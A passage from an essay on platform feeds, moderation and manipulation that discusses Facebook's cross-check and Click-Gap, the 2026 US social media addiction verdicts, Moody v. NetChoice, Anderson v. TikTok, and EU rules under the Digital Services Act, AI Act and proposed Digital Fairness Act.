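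They contrast this with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook secretly filtered cheerful or gloomy posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether their moods would change. In both cases, Facebook altered feeds without asking anyone. But it was open about its campaign against false news and wasn't using people as a means to learn something. The users in the experiment were test subjects who had no chance to refuse.

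Castro and colleagues' defence of Click-Gap assumes that it demoted the right sites. A young local newspaper might also get most of its readers from Facebook, and demoting it would leave people less well informed. To show that such policies work, they cite a 75% fall in the sharing of false news, but that fall followed a ban on advertisements by false news sites. Demoting a controversial figure is also harder to justify than demoting an anonymous website, because many users follow him to hear what he thinks.

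Aird raises a different problem about who does the interfering. He grants that removing misinformation can work and may sometimes be justified. But he argues that whoever controls what people can read should be well placed to serve readers' interest in knowing the truth. Only governments and very large companies can remove misinformation on the necessary scale, and neither is well placed. Companies profit when false stories keep people on the site, and governments have often misled their own citizens. He concludes that removing misinformation may be effective but still unusable as a policy.

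One could object that censorship for corrupt purposes is no longer paternalism, since it isn't meant to improve anyone's beliefs. Aird answers with a hypothetical government that takes on censorship powers to fight a pandemic, uses them well, and later uses them to silence journalists. Even if the later censorship isn't paternalism, it was possible only because of the earlier policy.

His warning is a good reason not to give a company new powers casually, but a weaker reason for the company to leave misinformation alone. If Facebook stops demoting false stories, its engagement-based ranking still determines how far they spread, so the same untrustworthy company remains in control. Aird's evidence that companies profit from falsehoods counts at least as strongly against that ranking as against demotion. Companies can also give up some control, for example by letting outside bodies set the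 standards and publish the errors, although this helps only with users who trust those bodies.

### What would change the verdict?

A public rule makes selection easier to defend if it describes what the company actually does. Facebook's rules were public throughout the cross-check affair, but users didn't know that the company applied them differently to people on its lists. The Oversight Board recommended publishing the criteria for the lists and marking some of the protected accounts, such as those of politicians and business partners. A user who sees a rule-breaking post from a marked account would at least know that the post might still be up because of who wrote it.

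Stated reasons help users interpret a decision, for instance by distinguishing a ban for harassment from a ban for false medical claims. They can also help users test the company's honesty. If the company says it banned one person for harassment but leaves up the same conduct by another, anyone can point out the inconsistency.

A right of appeal mainly protects speakers, but the results of appeals are useful to everyone. Besides its lists, cross-check used an algorithm to select posts from any user for a second look. Of the selected posts that Meta's reviewers reached, 70% to 80% broke no rule. The algorithm looked for likely mistakes, so the error rate for ordinary posts must be far lower, but the figure shows that many people lose posts they were entitled to publish. In mid-2022, around a third of the content in cross-check could not go to the Oversight Board.

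User control would do the most to answer the complaint that platforms manipulate their audiences. If people could see that a company had demoted the broadcaster, and could reverse this in their own feeds, the influence would be visible and partly their own choice. Most would probably leave the setting alone, just as most X users keep the ranked feed, so the default would still matter. User control also can't settle how to treat speech that endangers other people. It wouldn't help the nurses, because the followers most likely to harass them would be the first to restore the broadcaster.

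With these changes, some of the five decisions would become ordinary editing. A demotion that everyone can see and reverse is no more manipulative than a librarian keeping a book in the storeroom. An owner who openly promotes the opinions he likes is running something like a partisan newspaper, which people can discount or avoid. A company that has to give its true reasons for banning someone can't use a pretext.

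The profitable exception is different because, on Klenk's account, it would be manipulative even if the company disclosed it. Suppose the company announced that it was keeping the broadcaster because outrage is good for business. Users would know about the influence but could still lose their evenings to arguments with him, just as Klenk's recovering alcoholic relapses although she knows what her colleague is doing. The company would still be manipulating them because it would still not care whether they had any good reason to be angry. To avoid manipulating them on this account, it would have to hold him to the rule it applies to everyone else.

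## How does the law treat addictive feeds and choices about speakers?

Courts and regulators usually decide whether a company broke a particular legal duty, and seldom have to decide whether it manipulated its users in the philosophical sense. The duties differ for feed design and the choice of speakers. In the United States, juries have begun to hold companies liable for designs that keep young people scrolling, while the Supreme Court treats a company's choice of speakers as its own protected speech. The European Union regulates both, mainly by requiring companies to assess risks, give reasons and offer alternatives. The American distinction is hard to apply when the same ranking system keeps people on the app and determines which speakers they see.

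### Feeds as harmful products

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. For decades it made lawsuits over harm from social media hard to bring to trial. A California woman known in court as KGM sued over how the apps work rather than what users posted, pointing to endless feeds, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

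On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors concluded the companies knew the design or operation of their platforms was likely to be dangerous for minors and failed to give adequate warning. The jury awarded the plaintiff, KGM, $3 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. It recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding malice, oppression or fraud. Two of the twelve jurors disagreed throughout, but the verdict required only nine votes.

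KGM's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that social media caused her depression. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. The verdict settles who pays in one case, but it is much weaker evidence about how often such feeds harm people.

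Mark Zuckerberg argued to the jury that people would not keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) also describes an internal memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves explains how a user can keep coming back while getting only a small part of the value she could have had.

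According to Michigan Public, no earlier jury had held that a social media app could be a defective product. But the jurors decided claims of negligence and failure to warn, which depend on what the companies knew and did as well as on the product. The legal theory that won is close to Graff's comparison between a harmful feed and a neglected building.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google had already said they would appeal. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied an appeal by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which had claimed immunity under Section 230. Thousands of similar suits can therefore go ahead, according to CBS News's *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*, but the plaintiffs still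 have to prove their cases.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million, far more than it owed in the Los Angeles case, for misleading people about how safe children were on its platforms. The state had sued under its consumer protection law. DW reports that the jury also found "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Much of the case concerned sexual predators and what Meta had told the public about them, so it is less of a precedent for suits over infinite scroll. A judge was due to consider from May whether Meta had also created a public nuisance, and the state wanted the court to order changes to the apps.

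### Are design claims really about content?

Critics of these lawsuits object that they are really about content. They argue that infinite scroll can harm people only through the posts it delivers, since nobody would stay up all night scrolling through posts that bored them. KGM's testimony gives this objection some support. She said that she had developed body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, as she kept comparing herself with others. If other people's pictures caused the harm, Section 230 should arguably have protected the companies.

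The plaintiffs answer that although users post the videos, the companies built features such as autoplay, and that a midnight notification can wake a child whatever it is about. The jurors in Los Angeles were instructed to ignore the content KGM had watched and read.

One can test this answer by keeping the posts the same and changing how the app delivers them. Suppose two apps offer a teenager the same videos. One plays them without a break, and she watches for three hours. The other stops after every ten videos to ask whether she wants to continue, and she leaves after one hour. The design accounts for two of the three hours, even though she would have left both apps at once if the videos had been dull. Harm often has more than one cause, and a lawsuit over the design the defendant built is not a disguised lawsuit over the posts.

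The same test gives less support to the claim about body image. Twenty idealised photographs prompt the same comparison whether or not the feed is endless. Beauty filters are the platform's own tool, but otherwise the design contributes mainly through the recommender system, which chooses those photographs and then finds more like them. It is hard to describe that harm without mentioning what the photographs show. The plaintiffs' answer is therefore strong for autoplay and notifications but weaker for ranking.

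### Choosing speakers as protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. It also protects private editors from orders to print what they would rather leave out. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to protect speakers from platforms. Florida barred large platforms from banning candidates for office, and Texas barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws.

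In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two cases back to the lower courts without upholding or striking down either state law, because those courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page. A company that compiles other people's posts and leaves some out under its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not force it to carry more of one side just to improve the balance of public debate. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, considered this part of the opinion non-binding.

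This reasoning protects a company that bans a broadcaster under a published rule. It seems to give the same protection to an owner who has engineers boost the commentators he agrees with, because a partisan editor has the same rights as a fair one. The protection doesn't depend on whether the audience knows about the choice, although that knowledge matters most under several accounts of manipulation. American law can therefore permit a choice that would be wrong under those accounts.

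Even a duty to explain such choices is legally doubtful in the United States. The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to give speakers reasons for removing their posts. One appeals court thought Florida's version was probably unconstitutional because explaining millions of decisions would burden platforms, while another upheld the Texas version. The Supreme Court set both judgments aside and left the question open.

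*Moody* left open a second question that matters more for feeds. In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company expresses anything when its algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

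### The inquiry into platform "censorship"

In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship". It invited the public to describe how platforms had banned them, reduced their reach or cut off their income.

The best case for the inquiry rests on ordinary consumer law. A company that promises to enforce its rules evenly, and secretly doesn't, has deceived its customers, whichever side benefits. Giving a false reason for a ban could fall under the same principle. An agreement between rival companies on whom to exclude might also break competition law. Neither theory requires the government to decide which opinions deserve more reach.

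The case against it begins with *Moody*. If a state can't order a platform to rebalance its speakers, a federal agency shouldn't be able to get the same result by threatening an expensive investigation. Companies that fear the agency may also favour the governing party's supporters without being ordered to. Deception would also be hard to prove, because platforms usually reserve wide discretion in their terms of service. And collecting complaints can't show bias without evidence of how the platform treated other people who behaved the same way.

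### When a recommendation is the company's own speech

If a feed is the company's own expression, the company may lose some of its immunity for what the feed recommends. TikTok lost some of its immunity this way in *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in August 2024. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. According to her mother's lawsuit, TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her For You feed.

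The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendation to Nylah was TikTok's own speech, because under *Moody* a platform's selection of posts is its own expression. Since Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that somebody else provides, the court concluded that it didn't bar a claim based on the recommendation. The court added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

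The second step is open to question. An anthology can express its editor's taste even though other people wrote the poems, and Congress arguably meant Section 230 to protect this kind of selection. Still, the decision exposes a tension in the companies' position, since they describe ranking as their own speech when a state regulates their feeds but describe the result as other people's speech when a parent sues.

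### A mirror of the user's interests

On August 5, 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, took up the question that *Moody* had left open. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had asked him to block parts of a state law on "addictive feeds", which are feeds that a platform personalises from a user's past behaviour. According to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026), the contested provisions bar platforms from sending such feeds to minors without a parent's verifiable consent. Platforms must also switch personalisation off by default, limit a minor's default feed to an hour a day and, by 2027, assess whether each user is a minor.

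Davila refused because he thought the companies were unlikely to win their First Amendment challenge. He accepted that content moderation can be expressive, as when a platform's decision to bar self-harm content has a "moral valence". But he described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, and it doesn't need an opinion about cats to do so. The ruling is preliminary, so the final outcome could still differ.

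Davila's view that personalised recommendations reflect the user seems to conflict with the Third Circuit's view that they are TikTok's speech. The two courts were applying different laws, and the mother in *Anderson* alleged that TikTok knew about the challenge. Even so, the companies lost both times, and they could reasonably complain that a feed should not count as speech only when that hurts their case.

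Comparing a feed to a mirror is also imperfect, because people at X choose how much weight to give each reaction its model predicts. Another company could use the same behaviour to give the same user a very different feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. A state would also have little reason to protect children from a feed that reflected their interests, so the law makes more sense if the feed reflects their reactions rather than what they would choose on reflection.

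None of this shows that engagement weights are a message. Someone chose them, but someone also chooses a slot machine's odds, and few people would call those odds an opinion.

### One ranking system with two jobs

Davila's distinction can work even when the same calculation both ranks and moderates posts. Suppose a system predicts a 15-year-old's reactions and scores one post 0.6 and another 0.4 (the figures are invented). The company halves the scores of posts about extreme diets, including the first post, which falls to 0.3 and second place. On Davila's reasoning, the company expresses a judgement when it halves the score, but not when its system produces the original scores. California can forbid predictions based on the teenager's past behaviour, and the company can still demote diet posts in whatever order remains.

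Editorial judgement is harder to distinguish from engagement-driven ranking when the same weight can serve both purposes. Facebook named its 2018 formula "meaningful social interactions", which suggests a view about what people ought to see. Giving replies a high weight looks like an editorial judgement if the company does it because it values conversation, but like the number-crunching Davila had in mind if it does it because replies bring people back. The code is the same in both cases, so companies have a reason to describe their engagement weights as values. In the Third Circuit, doing so would weaken their legal protection, because Section 230 protects a feed less the more it counts as the company's speech.

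A government could abuse the distinction too. Officials who disliked a group of commentators whose reach depended on angry replies could ban ranking by predicted replies in the name of public health. The ban would not mention anyone's opinions, but those commentators would lose most of their audience. Conservatives made a similar complaint about the platforms' rules on Covid and election fraud, which raised the question of why the platforms chose those rules. A court would have to ask the same question about the government's ban.

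A ban on autoplay, an hourly limit or a bar on using past behaviour can be applied without knowing what a post is about. A duty to stop recommending too many videos about dieting depends on the subject, so it would be much easier to challenge in the United States.

### How Europe regulates feeds

European law does not draw the sharp line between speech and design that American law does, although companies and users in Europe also have rights to free expression. The most important statute is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services across the EU. The AI Act also bans certain kinds of manipulation.

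| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Services that host users' posts | Reasons to the person affected for a removal, demotion, suspension or loss of income |
| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | Platforms, except small firms | A free complaint procedure for at least six months, and access to an independent body whose decisions are not binding |
| DSA, Article 25 | Platforms, except small firms | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair free and informed decisions |
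| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Regular assessment of "systemic" risks, and effective measures to reduce them |
| DSA, Article 38 | The same very large platforms | At least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | No manipulative techniques of certain kinds that are likely to cause significant harm |

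In its cases on addictive design, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has relied on the duty to assess and reduce risks. On July 10, 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations could lead to compulsive use, and had disregarded information about how long minors spent on Instagram and Facebook at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It also found that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

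This goes much further than a warning label, and its legal basis is open to challenge. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or define addictive design, so the Commission has to derive specific design requirements from a general duty to reduce risk. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis "contestable" and argues that the announcement is better understood as strategic and symbolic. Meta can inspect the file and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission rules against Meta, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

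On November 6, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*). It had already objected to TikTok's autoplay and infinite scroll in February. The new finding concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches one video about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The alleged harm is to mental health, and it can come from repetition alone. Liu and colleagues tested for changes in opinion instead, and found hardly any when they showed people sequences of increasingly extreme political videos on their copy of YouTube.

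Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that ordinary moderation misses this problem because each video may comply with TikTok's rules, so there is nothing to remove. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row, but it doesn't disclose in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it tolerates. To support its estimate of the remaining risk, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

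The Commission also found that pressing "not interested" might not change what TikTok recommends, because the system gives viewing time priority over the user's request. *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on explicit preferences. Of the regulatory demands described here, this comes closest to telling a company to rank by what users want on reflection. It would help a user who lingers on weight-loss videos and wishes she didn't, but would do less for someone with an eating disorder who deliberately asks for them.

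TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok too can reply before any final decision.

### Reasons, appeals and a feed without profiling

Article 17 of the DSA makes most hidden moderation unlawful in the EU, because a platform that demotes someone's post for breaking its rules has to tell the author and explain why. The explanation must include the facts, the rule or law behind the decision, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge it. The requirement has exceptions, such as for high-volume deceptive advertising.

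The duty applies only to restrictions that a platform imposes because a post is illegal or breaks its terms. A post that reaches nobody because the system predicts few reactions has not been restricted in this sense. Nobody gets a statement when the platform spares a speaker who brings in money, or when the owner boosts a friend. If the platform spared the broadcaster, nurses who had reported his harassment could use the complaint procedure to contest the decision to leave his posts up. If the owner secretly boosted a friend, no particular person would have a decision to appeal against, although a very large platform might have to treat the boost as a risk to public debate under Article 34.

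Audiences get less from these rules than authors do. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, which lets researchers count restrictions by type and by company. But the entries don't reproduce the posts, so nobody can check from them whether a platform treated two similar speakers alike. Citizens still can't find out which movements a platform is holding back, though Brown thinks they should know.

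Article 38 gives users more control over ranking, within limits. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts doesn't use it, but neither does a list of the country's most popular posts, which could still favour angry ones. The law also doesn't require platforms to make a feed without profiling the default. People who switch to one keep the accounts they followed while the algorithm was on, so the algorithm may still influence some of what they see.

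### What counts as manipulation in European law

Article 25 of the DSA uses the word "manipulates" without defining it. It typically targets interfaces that nag people, hide an option or make it harder to leave a service than to join. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for selling its blue tick, once a sign that an account was authentic, without properly checking who the buyers were. This is a rare case of a regulator punishing a platform for giving users a misleading cue about whom to trust.

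The article doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers, and it binds only online platforms. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would apply to every business with an online interface. Its central ban covers interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

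The word "likely" means that a regulator would not have to prove intent, so the test is closer to Graff's predictable risk than to Noggle's attempt to cause a mistake. The draft also makes continuing to use a service count as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law has traditionally protected decisions about buying things, but with this wording it could also protect a viewer who has paid nothing and is still watching at eleven o'clock after meaning to stop at ten.

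The proposal is narrower on personal weaknesses. The Commission's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it. That article protects consumers whom the advertiser knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, and it bars profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. If an advertiser inferred from other data that an adult was lonely and used this to target them, only a more general rule could prohibit it.

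The AI Act's ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. To be banned, a technique must have the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

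These conditions exclude most of what critics dislike about feeds. An hour of lost sleep is probably not significant harm, though months of compulsive use might be. A feed that has learned to make one user angry has the required kind of effect, but if nobody at the company knew, it is doubtful that anyone used a manipulative technique "purposefully". The case would be stronger if managers had discovered the pattern and left it in place.

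Consumer law protects people mainly as consumers. Suppose a platform secretly promotes a commentator, and a user concludes that half the country agrees with him. This may change her vote, but she has bought nothing and would have stayed on the app anyway, so the Digital Fairness Act's test of economic behaviour would probably not cover her mistake.
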